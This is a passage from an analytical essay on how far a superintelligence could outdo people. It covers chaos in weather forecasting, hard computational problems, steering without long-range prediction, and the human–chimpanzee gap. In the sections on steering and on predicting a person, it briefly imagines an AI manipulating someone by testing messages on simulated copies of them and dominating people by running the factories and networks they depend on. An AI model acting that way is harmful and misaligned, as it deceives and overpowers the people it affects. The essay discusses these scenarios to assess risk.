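The twenty days in the example above depend on the assumption that errors of every size double at the same rate. In the atmosphere, small errors grow much faster than large ones. Selz and Craig (2015), in *Upscale Error Growth in a High-Resolution Simulation of a Summertime Weather Event*, added tiny disturbances to a simulation of four summer days over Europe. At first the errors grew by a factor of 2.7 every half-hour. Over about 20 hours the growth slowed, until errors in the large weather patterns took 12 hours to grow by the same factor. At the initial rate, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about three and a half hours, compared with about three and a half days at the later rate.

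The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could make the horizon finite, however good the measurements. Suppose observing features half as large extends the horizon by four days, the next halving adds two days, and the one after that adds one. If the gains keep shrinking this way, they never total more than eight days. With a constant doubling time, the horizon could keep growing forever, though slowly, so Lorenz's limit is stricter than the logarithmic one. It is still not known whether the real atmosphere has such a strict limit.

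Forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are currently useful for about ten days. The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting errors in the starting data by 90% would extend this to about fifteen days. In Penn State's account of the research, co-author Kerry Emanuel puts the limit at "around two weeks", which is close to Lorenz's estimate. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, place it similarly, about a week beyond present forecasts.

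According to a description of related work from LMU Munich, if a forecast's starting error fell a thousandfold, rain and rising warm air would cause most of the early error growth, and their effects on larger weather patterns would make further improvement impossible. So the first tenfold gain in precision might extend forecasts by five days, and further gains might add very little. If the error instead kept doubling every two days, the next hundredfold gain would add another thirteen days.

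### Forecasts from machine-learned models

Some recent work with AI weather models challenges the two-week limit. These models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, without solving the equations of physics. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to produce forecasts for 2020. The forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a standard test and still showed traces of skill after 33 days.

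However, Vonich and Hakim made these forecasts after the event, using the weather that had followed. They ran GraphCast from the recorded starting conditions, compared the result with what had happened, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Over 732 starting times, this cut the ten-day error by an average of 86 per cent. They say they don't know whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast.

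Their method is closer to steering than to forecasting. GraphCast is itself chaotic, with errors that double about once a day, so tiny changes to the starting conditions can move its forecast a long way towards a known outcome. Longer forecasts required finer changes. With ordinary computer arithmetic, accurate to about seven digits, Vonich and Hakim stopped adjusting for outcomes beyond 14 days because they were running out of precision. With arithmetic accurate to about sixteen digits, they reached 32 days before running out of computer memory. This is roughly what the logarithmic formula predicts.

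The adjustments probably corrected some real errors in the data and also compensated for some of GraphCast's own faults. On average they strengthened tropical air circulation, which other evidence suggests the recorded data understate. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

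Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than meteorologists have believed. But AI models tend to leave out the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to set the two-week limit. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors correctly spread to larger scales over time, but the models did not reproduce the fast early growth at small scales well. The test used only one starting date. GraphCast also lacks this early growth, so we can't use its behaviour to judge how strongly the growth affects the real atmosphere. Still, Vonich and Hakim did check their forecasts against real weather, and defenders of the two-week limit have to explain why the forecasts matched it for so long.

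In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out small and fast-changing features. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A model that learned only from widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables predicted them about seven times better than one that learned from everything. It apparently learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up their errors.

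Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may have a simpler cause, since each step can add error, and a nine-day forecast takes nine steps with the first version and 216 with the second.

These results show that a forecaster can do better by ignoring details it can't follow, and they are a good reason to re-examine limits estimated from conventional simulations. But nobody has yet shown that an AI model can forecast day-to-day weather a month ahead without knowing the outcome.

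Statistical forecasts can reach much further ahead. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next March, but anyone with the weather records can estimate how often it rains there in March. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so these forecasts fail too.

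### Problems that take too long to solve

Some problems would remain hard even with perfect information. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes research into ordinary physical systems that nobody could predict even in principle. The physicist Cristopher Moore found an early example in 1990, when he showed that an idealised ball bouncing between suitably shaped mirrors can carry out any computation. Someone who knew the ball's exact starting position might still be unable to work out where it will end up, because doing so can require determining whether a computer program will run forever, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. A real ball could not compute for long, since the slightest disturbance would ruin the calculation.

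A more practical obstacle is that some problems could be solved by checking every possibility, but there are far too many to check. The usual example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of places. With 10 places there are 181,440 possible trips, with 20 about 6 × 10^16, and with 60 about 7 × 10^79, which is close to the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

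Clever methods avoid checking most of these trips. But if the travel times between places can be anything, every known method that always finds the shortest trip takes time that, in the worst cases, grows exponentially with the number of places. The same is true of thousands of other problems in scheduling, logistics and design, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists, but nobody has proved it. There is a million-dollar prize for settling the question.

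If each extra place doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more places in the same time. The same logarithmic relationship limits weather forecasts. More computing power therefore helps very little with the worst cases, but a better method can help a lot. One well-studied problem is to determine whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination of n choices takes 2^n steps. The best known methods take about 1.31^n, so they can handle about 2.6 times as many choices in the same number of steps. A superintelligence might find better methods still, but nobody knows how much better.

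In practice, the worst cases are often rare and a good approximation is often enough. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. For a list of 1.9 million towns and cities around the world, researchers have found a trip that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the best possible, so no AI could shorten it by more than that. These results show that hard problems need not stop an intelligent planner, but also that people with good software have left almost no headroom on this one.

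Some problems are hard even to approximate, such as finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know each other. Encryption is designed to be hard to break in the typical case. A common type has 2^128 possible keys, and a machine that tried 10^18 every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A superintelligence might discover a flaw in the encryption, but if there isn't one, its intelligence won't help it guess the key. It could still steal the key or trick someone into handing it over, as human spies and criminals usually do.

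### Steering without long-range prediction

Many readers of Heninger and Johnson objected that agents can often get what they want without predicting chaotic systems. Heninger himself gives the example of professional pinball players, who don't try to foresee a long series of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the discs as much as they can. Heninger treats this as evidence of a ceiling, because the players have to avoid part of the board. One reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into a position that requires performing like a genius.

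The reader's point seems right if the aim is a high score, which the experts achieve. Heninger is right about the narrower task of keeping the ball between the discs, but a low ceiling on one way of reaching a goal matters much less if there are other ways.

People also build things that work without a forecast, such as a roof that keeps out the rain. Sometimes they can remove the chaos. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from the end of another rod, which normally swings chaotically but balances upright if a motor shakes it fast enough.

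Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, since a small push can have a large effect. In the early 1980s NASA wanted to send an old satellite with little fuel left to a comet. The satellite's path was sensitive to the combined gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun, so engineers could redirect it with small, well-timed burns and several passes by the Moon. It reached the comet in 1985.

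Steering is easier than forecasting because each correction only has to work until the next one. Suppose errors double every two days and a controller brings the error back to one unit every morning. The error never exceeds about 1.4 units, and the controller can keep this up for years. If the controller loses contact for twenty days, the error grows about a thousandfold. So steering requires regular access to the system, up-to-date measurements and a way to push the system in the right direction, but no long-range forecast.

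AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) adds that corrections have to arrive before the errors have grown too large and act on the same things that the chaos amplifies. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would need to adjust their interventions every day. It also uses chaos to argue against a familiar kind of story, in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events that ends with factories built to kill everyone. No mind could plan such a chain in advance, because at some point the outcome would depend on something chaotic. An AI that could watch events and intervene again at each stage would not need to plan the whole chain in advance.

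Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random wins, loses and draws equally often on average against any opponent, so a superintelligence would do no better than a child. But this defence works only where random choices are good ones. Anyone who moves at random in chess loses quickly, and an army that tosses a coin to choose between two roads will still lose if the enemy can block both.

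A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay raised a different problem, which is that agents who are closer to events and can react faster may undo the effects of an intervention, even if they are much less intelligent. This would limit an AI that acted rarely and from a distance. It would give people little protection against an AI that runs the factories and networks they depend on, because that AI would react faster than they could.

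### Predicting and controlling a person

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate. *Chaos in Humans* collects the evidence for this chaos, which is strongest for small groups of nerve cells. For example, when a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the cells of the retina respond the same way to each flash. Above nine, the pattern repeats every two flashes, and above twelve, every four. Above fifteen, the response is chaotic.

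The evidence about the whole brain is less clear. Electrical recordings during epileptic seizures are plainly chaotic, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. AI Impacts admits that the results are more ambiguous than it had hoped and that people behave predictably in many ways, but it concludes that some brain activity becomes unpredictable in less than a second. If so, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. To dictate everything the person did, a controller would have to make corrections more than once a second, including some to microscopic events in the brain.

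This is a good argument against perfect control, but manipulators don't need that. Employers can't predict what each of their staff will think on a given morning, but they can be fairly sure that most will come to work. An AI trying to persuade someone could simulate many slightly different versions of that person, try a thousand messages on them, and send the one that worked most often. It would need only the odds of each response, which can be predictable even in a chaotic system. AI Impacts suggests comparing its argument with how well people can brainwash each other, but says it has not done so. Tests of how persuasive AI already is would be better evidence than recordings from nerve cells.

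Controlling one person over many years would take repeated contact, because their life depends on chance meetings, illnesses and other people's decisions as well as on their own brain. An AI that spoke to them once could not plan where they would be in ten years, but one that spoke to them every day could keep adjusting its approach, like the controller who corrects the error each morning. One commenter found this somewhat reassuring, because if an AI's influence needs constant upkeep, a person could escape it by going away to the countryside, though only if they had a reason to go and left their phone behind.

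### Which tasks the ceiling affects

The limit is firmest for forecasting particular events in chaotic systems long after the last measurement, such as the weather on a given day next year. It also rules out long, intricate plans that leave no chance to correct mistakes. People are already fairly close to the ceiling on some of these tasks. If the two-week limit is right, a perfect weather forecaster could predict only about five days further ahead than we can.

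Engineering is much less affected, because engineers choose what to build and can avoid designs whose behaviour they can't predict. They can also rely on averages. The air flowing over a wing is turbulent, and nobody can predict each swirl, but engineers can calculate the lift and drag well enough to build airliners. Mathematics involves no measurement error, so chaos doesn't limit it, but computational hardness does. No method can settle every mathematical question, and some proofs may be too long for anyone to find. Still, mathematicians can choose which questions to work on, and nothing in the theory of computation suggests that people can answer nearly all the questions worth answering.

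*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that a crude version of the chaos argument, in which chaos makes planning useless, would imply that people can't plan either. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world useful for planning. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this, and continued progress in science suggests it is false. Speed and numbers would also give machines a large advantage, even if none of them could predict next year's weather.

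Running a company, a government or a war falls in between, because success depends partly on distant events but leaders can change course. Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less in such work than in jobs with shorter horizons. According to AI Impacts, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that human leaders with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

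AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. In its view, chaos reduces the benefit of each further gain in intelligence but doesn't remove it, and the Swedish pattern could arise because leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. The data also show only who gets these jobs, not how well they do them. A better test would be whether more intelligent chief executives run more successful companies.

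## What the gap between humans and other apes shows

Nobody has met a mind that steers the world much better than people do, but people have roughly that advantage over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky used this comparison in a 2017 reply to Chollet. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says that people are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and that people control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees.

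The argument is that human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly in size and design, yet humans have enormously more power over the world, so another modest improvement, this time in a machine, could produce another enormous difference in power. This follows only if humans' greater power came from better individual brains, and if modest improvements above the human level would also produce enormous gains in power.

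### How different the brains are

The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated some six million years ago, a short time in evolution. A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, roughly three and a half times a chimpanzee's 390 or so. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have counted or estimated the nerve cells in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is responsible for much of our reasoning and planning. By their figures, we have less than three times as many as a chimpanzee. She describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain scaled up, with about as many cells as expected for a primate brain of its size.

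| Animal | Brain volume, in cubic centimetres | Nerve cells in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | about 90 | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 390 | 6 billion |
| Human | about 1,350 | 16 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,500 | 5.6 billion |

The elephant shows that volume is a poor guide, since its brain is more than three times the size of ours and has about a third as many cells in the cortex. The number of cells isn't a reliable guide to power either. The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion nerve cells in its cortex and no technology at all. (It has no hands, which must be part of the reason.)

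The macaque fits the argument less well. A chimpanzee's brain is about four times the size of a macaque's, and its cortex has three and a half times as many cells. That difference is at least as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans, but chimpanzees don't control the future of macaques. Macaques are far more numerous and live across much of Asia, while chimpanzees survive in shrinking patches of African forest. A difference of this size gave humans far more power than chimpanzees but gave chimpanzees hardly any more than macaques, so something besides its size must matter.

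### What Yudkowsky infers from the fossils

Fossils give a rough record of how the human brain grew. About 3 million years ago *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, had a brain of some 450 cubic centimetres. By 1.5 million years ago *Homo erectus* had reached about 900, and our own species has had about 1,350 since it appeared some 300,000 years ago. The brain gained about 450 cubic centimetres in the first 1.5 million years and about the same in the next 1.2 million. Relative to its size, it grew somewhat more slowly in the later period.

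Yudkowsky argues that if returns to intelligence (how much outcomes improve with each further increase in cognitive ability) were falling steeply, each new gain in performance should have taken evolution far more effort than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to us did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concludes that the effort needed for each gain was not rising sharply as evolution approached the human level. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, though he thinks a more careful analysis comes to much the same conclusion.

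One weakness is that elapsed time doesn't measure how much selection the growth required. If selection for intelligence grew stronger over the period, brains could have grown steadily even as each increase became harder to achieve. Another is that skulls show brain size but not ability. *Homo erectus* and its descendants made the same general kind of stone hand-axe for more than a million years, with only modest refinements, while their brains grew by about half. They may have been improving at things that leave no trace, such as hunting together or talking. But the stone tools give little sign that each increase in brain size brought a matching increase in ability.

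We also can't infer from our existence alone how hard it was for evolution to produce human intelligence, because of a selection effect. Only an intelligent species can study its own evolution, so we would find a successful path behind us even if such paths were extremely rare. One commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay about how suddenly AI might improve, raises an extreme version of this possibility, in which culture needed an extraordinarily unlikely set of mutations all at once. The commenter doesn't believe this happened, and the gradual growth of the skulls is some evidence against it.

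A weak form of Yudkowsky's inference survives these objections. The fossil record doesn't suggest that brains were approaching a limit, but it doesn't show that ability was rising steadily either.

### The power came long after the brains

People twelve thousand years ago had brains as large as ours, but there were probably fewer than ten million of them, and they had no cities, metal tools or writing. Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humanity now harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, while a chimpanzee gets only the energy it can digest. The human figure is roughly 2,400 watts per person, or about 25 times the energy in a person's food. Nearly all of the growth in human energy use happened without any increase in brain size.

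The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that accumulated culture explains most of what people can do. Each generation learns what earlier ones discovered, adds a little and passes it on, until people are using techniques that none of them could have invented alone. To show how little people can do with intelligence alone, he imagines dropping fifty people and fifty capuchin monkeys into an African forest without equipment, and expects the monkeys to survive better.

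That is a thought experiment, but there are real cases. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived comfortably. They ate plenty of nardoo, a local fern, but did not prepare it as the local people did, and they grew weaker. A third man, John King, survived because the local people took him in.

In north-western Greenland in the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and they went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them. They were as intelligent as their grandparents and badly needed the kayaks, so intelligence and motivation were evidently not enough to recover a lost technique within a generation.

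But culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised among people don't acquire human language or science. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. A chimpanzee's mouth and throat are badly suited to speech, but chimpanzees that learned hand signs also fell far short of an ordinary three-year-old's use of language. Some difference in the brain lets people absorb culture. Researchers disagree about whether it is a general superiority in thinking or a more specific talent for learning from others.

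### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If people simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin at every kind of task. But if people have a special talent for culture, at some age children should be no better than apes at handling objects but already far better at dealing with other minds.

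The participants were 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between hiding places, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach food. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do.

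| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and understanding intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

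The gap was widest in learning from a demonstration. In one task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the apes tried to bite and break the tube, while the toddlers copied the experimenter. Herrmann told the newspaper that without their social skills "children would progress very little beyond apes."

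The totals depend heavily on a few trials. Only three trials involved demonstrations, but they counted for a third of the social score. Without them, the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The tie on physical tasks depends largely on a single trial with the stick, which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees passed and only 23 per cent of the children. Without that trial, the children score about 80 per cent on cause and effect against the chimpanzees' 63, and lead by about five points on physical tasks as a whole. Guessing could also produce some correct answers on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which would tend to hide differences between the species on physical tasks.

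Herrmann and colleagues themselves note that the children did better on the tasks about hidden causes. They suggest that an ability to reason about causes no one can see, including other people's thoughts, might set people apart. That ability would be more general than social learning, and closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

The children's age also limits what the result shows. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal's explanation that the researchers chose an age when children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The tie on physical tasks was therefore largely built into the experiment, and the more informative finding is that the same children were already far ahead socially. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them, so general intelligence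 may simply develop later than social skill. Ruling that out would require following children as they grew up without any teaching, which would be unethical.

Even so, the tie is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger brain is better at everything. A child's brain at two and a half is already about 80 per cent of its adult size and nearly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet the children were hardly better than the chimpanzees at finding hidden food.

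The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that the children had the advantage of being tested by their own species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a person or with another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children in the test room, so shyness doesn't explain the apes' low scores. On balance, the experiment is good evidence that people have an early and unusual talent for learning from others, but much weaker evidence that adults have no general advantage in thinking.

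### How a small change in copying can have a large effect

If the decisive difference between humans and other apes is a talent for learning from others, a modest change in the brain could have an enormous effect without making anyone much cleverer. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland on how reliably one animal copies a skill from another. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, it lasts for about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. Raising the chance to 95 per cent halves the error rate and so doubles the skill's life to about twenty learners.

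The effect becomes much stronger once old skills help people find new ones. Suppose a group keeps 95 per cent of its skills from one generation to the next, and invents four new skills for every hundred it has. Its stock of skills shrinks by 1 per cent a generation. If a slightly better memory for what others do raises the share it keeps to 97 per cent, the stock grows by 1 per cent instead. After a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, a group that keeps 95 per cent has lost almost all its skills, while one that keeps 97 per cent has about 20,000 times as many as it started with.

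The example shows how a threshold could work, though real cultures don't follow such a simple formula. A commenter on the essay objects that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to pick up than building a house, so better copying might add teachable skills one at a time, with no sudden jump. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about thresholds with a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001 more, the reaction grows until something stops it.

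If people owe their power to greater individual ability, an AI with still more ability should be still more powerful. If they owe it to crossing a threshold for accumulating culture, that particular jump can happen only once, and an AI trained on human writing has already passed that threshold. Further improvements would still make the AI's knowledge grow faster, but there may be no second threshold of the same kind.

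### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason not to expect a repeat. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that chimpanzee evolution was not selecting for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Those abilities made people powerful, but they made little difference to how many offspring a chimpanzee had. Evolution also works mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even if the group later benefits. So simple changes that would have made apes much better at culture could go unused for millions of years, and the improvement looked sudden when it came. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements earlier and in smaller steps.

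Dogs are a small piece of evidence in his favour. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, after thousands of generations of living with people. Selection can evidently improve an animal's social skills a good deal without giving it an ape's brain. But the dogs' skill is in following human signals, and they haven't begun to accumulate a culture of their own.

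Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution didn't select for the ability to build nuclear power stations, but he is impressed that selection for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people produced minds that could build them. Natural selection can't have added very many new genes in the time available, so he infers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain opened up a huge range of new abilities at once. He sees this as a fact about which minds are possible, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

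He also objects to the assumption that a slightly worse design should have only a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what he calls our "brain tech", but nowhere near 10 per cent of our effect on the environment. This is a good argument against the view that large effects always arrive gradually. It is less effective against the cultural explanation, because a threshold for copying would also give two nearly identical brains enormously different effects.

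*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives rough probabilities for three possible main reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. It may be of little use to them until they are cleverer in other ways (40 per cent), evolution may not have selected for it directly (45 per cent), or it may be too complicated for them to acquire (15 per cent). Christiano's argument depends on the second. The essay adds that AI developers might overlook a simple and powerful idea just as evolution did, and that someone who had never seen cultural learning probably wouldn't have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

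Most of this exchange is about how suddenly AI might pass us rather than how far it could go. Christiano expects AI to become incredibly powerful, but he expects very powerful AI to come first. His premise supports the case for a lot of headroom in science, because it implies that evolution never selected for scientific ability.

### Pope's explanation for the speed

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, quantifies the cultural explanation. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Some writers expect one because human abilities leapt ahead of biological evolution, but Pope thinks the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

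Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes carry information forward. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one adjustment in the same time. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Humans advanced so quickly because culture saved some of the learning that had previously been lost with each death.

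AI developers don't throw away nearly all their learning in this way. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, and Pope doubts that all the preliminary tuning of GPT-4 used as much computation as its final training run. He concludes that developers can't make a similar gain by keeping learning they now discard. He still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems take over AI research or start gathering their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave people.

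Pope's factor of 100,000 is very uncertain, because nobody knows how one adjustment in a brain compares with one generation of natural selection. His description of AI also leaves out what a model learns during use. A model that solves a hard problem in one conversation normally can't access the solution in the next, unless someone saves it in a file or adds it to later training data. This is a little like an animal's discoveries being lost when it dies. If developers found a reliable way for millions of copies to keep and combine what they learn at work, AI might make some of the gains that Pope thinks are unavailable to it.

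His argument also doesn't show how much better than people a mind could become, because it explains only why people improved so quickly after culture began.

### Vinding's steps that happen only once

Vinding makes a stronger claim, which does bear on headroom. He calls the analogy deceptive because the two great differences between people and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one. People express abstract ideas in language and build on their ancestors' inventions, and chimpanzees do neither. Nobody can take either step again. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, for example, but no refinement will match the change from having no theory to having one. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets so well that a superintelligence could improve their forecasts only slightly.

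He also denies that a superintelligence would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a chimpanzee's. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish can't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can understand a good deal about many kinds of mind, including more capable ones. The writer Ramez Naam makes the same point about a computer built around a star, saying that we could still work out how much it could calculate and how long its signals would take to reach another star.

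This seems right about understanding in general terms, but that kind of understanding gives little protection in a contest. A chess player can know the rules perfectly, and know roughly how the opposing program works, and still lose every game. Knowing the basic laws of a subject also leaves the work of applying them. Physicists have had the equations that govern ordinary chemistry since the 1920s, but chemists still can't calculate how most large molecules will behave. The headroom in designing a drug or a material is mostly in using those laws, and people are much further from the best possible performance at that than at predicting eclipses.

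A step from zero to one is also easier to recognise afterwards than to rule out in advance. Before language existed, nobody could have listed it as a missing ability. We can already name some candidates for the next step, such as copying a skilled mind exactly or letting a mind inspect and rewrite its own workings, neither of which people can do. These might matter much less than language did, but we can't tell from Vinding's argument.

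Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* also separates cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations no more efficient. Many machines already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency at most a couple of times. This is a useful warning against expecting intelligence to produce instant power. But efficiency measures only how well a machine does its present job. A perfectly efficient steam engine would be useless for making a vaccine, and most of the growth in human power came from inventing new kinds of machine.

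### An AI would start with our culture

Henrich's explanation implies that an AI should be compared with a whole civilisation rather than a single person. A machine that outperformed any individual but lacked what others had learned would have little power, like a brilliant castaway. This gives humans less of an advantage than it seems to, because training gives an AI much of what people have written down, far more than any person could read. It still misses skills that people pass on only by showing each other, and knowledge that companies and governments keep secret.

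An AI could also pass on what it learns far more reliably than people can, because developers can copy a trained model exactly. In the earlier example, a group that kept 97 per cent of its skills each generation and invented four new ones for every hundred would take about 70 generations to double its number of skills. If it lost none, it would take about 18. A generation of AI models lasts months or a few years, compared with about 25 years for people.

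These figures exaggerate the advantage, because libraries already preserve most scientific knowledge, and new discoveries have to wait for experiments. Going from no shared knowledge to some may also matter much more than going from good sharing to perfect sharing. But they show that the cultural explanation doesn't imply a low ceiling. If people became powerful by sharing and building on knowledge, a machine that did this much better could be more powerful still, even if it reasoned no better than a person.

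Yudkowsky adds that everything people gained from farming, science and computers came while their brains stayed the same, whereas a machine could use its discoveries to give itself a larger or faster brain. But the comparison with apes was meant to establish whether a larger brain would be much more capable, and the example of the macaque suggests that a larger one doesn't always bring more power.

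The comparison with chimpanzees shows that two minds built on nearly the same plan can differ enormously in their power over the world. A machine only somewhat better than people might therefore still dominate them, as people dominate chimpanzees. But we can't predict the size of the next gap from this one. Someone who had measured only macaques and chimpanzees would have predicted that tripling the brain again would change very little, and would have been badly wrong. Someone who measures only chimpanzees and people could be just as wrong by expecting too much from the next increase.

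## Whether a better mind could skip the stepping stones

Shapira and Stanley applied the theory of stepping stones to the history of the computer. Engineers finished ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1945. Stanley thought a mind that set out to build such a machine in 1844 would have failed. ENIAC ran on vacuum tubes, which came from people exploring electricity out of curiosity, and someone looking for a computer would have had no reason to study them. Shapira replied that people lacked the intelligence to see the way, and that a mind with enough foresight could have skipped tubes and gone straight to a modern electronic computer.

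### What a mind in 1844 could have worked out

Much of the computer needed no new discoveries about nature. By 1844 Charles Babbage had spent ten years designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer with a store for numbers, a separate unit for arithmetic and punched cards for the program. He never built it, partly for lack of money. The British government had spent about £17,000 on his earlier, simpler calculator before giving up on it in 1842. In 1991 the Science Museum in London built another of his calculators from his drawings, with parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could make, and it worked. The Analytical Engine would have been much harder to build than that machine, which could only produce tables, but its main principles were sound.

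There was also an electrical route to the computer. Telegraph engineers already had the relay, a switch that uses one electric current to turn another on or off. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and in 1937 Claude Shannon showed that circuits of relays can carry out any operation in it. Four years later Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in Berlin with more than 2,000 relays. Shannon's proof doesn't depend on any measurement, so someone could have found it about ninety years earlier.

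Vacuum tubes work because a hot wire in a vacuum gives off electrons, whose flow an electric field can control. In 1844 nobody knew that electrons existed, and nothing in the physics of the time implied that a hot wire would behave like this. Thomas Edison came across the effect in the 1880s while trying to find out why his light bulbs were going dark. Transistors needed extremely pure crystals as well as quantum theory, which physicists developed to explain measurements that nobody had made by 1844.

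So Shapira is probably right that a better mind could have built a computer decades early, but wrong that it could have gone straight to an electronic one. This matters because Zuse's machine took nearly a second to add two numbers, while ENIAC, which was electronic, could do 5,000 additions a second.

Stanley could answer that the relay was itself a stepping stone, invented for the telegraph. By his definition, a relay computer was a modest objective in 1844, because its parts already existed. But people still took almost a century to build one. If people can overlook a modest objective for that long, a mind better at seeing what existing parts could do would have a lot of room to outperform them.

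A better mind could depend less on new stepping stones by deducing more from existing data, simulating experiments instead of running them, or finding new stepping stones faster.

### Deducing more from existing data

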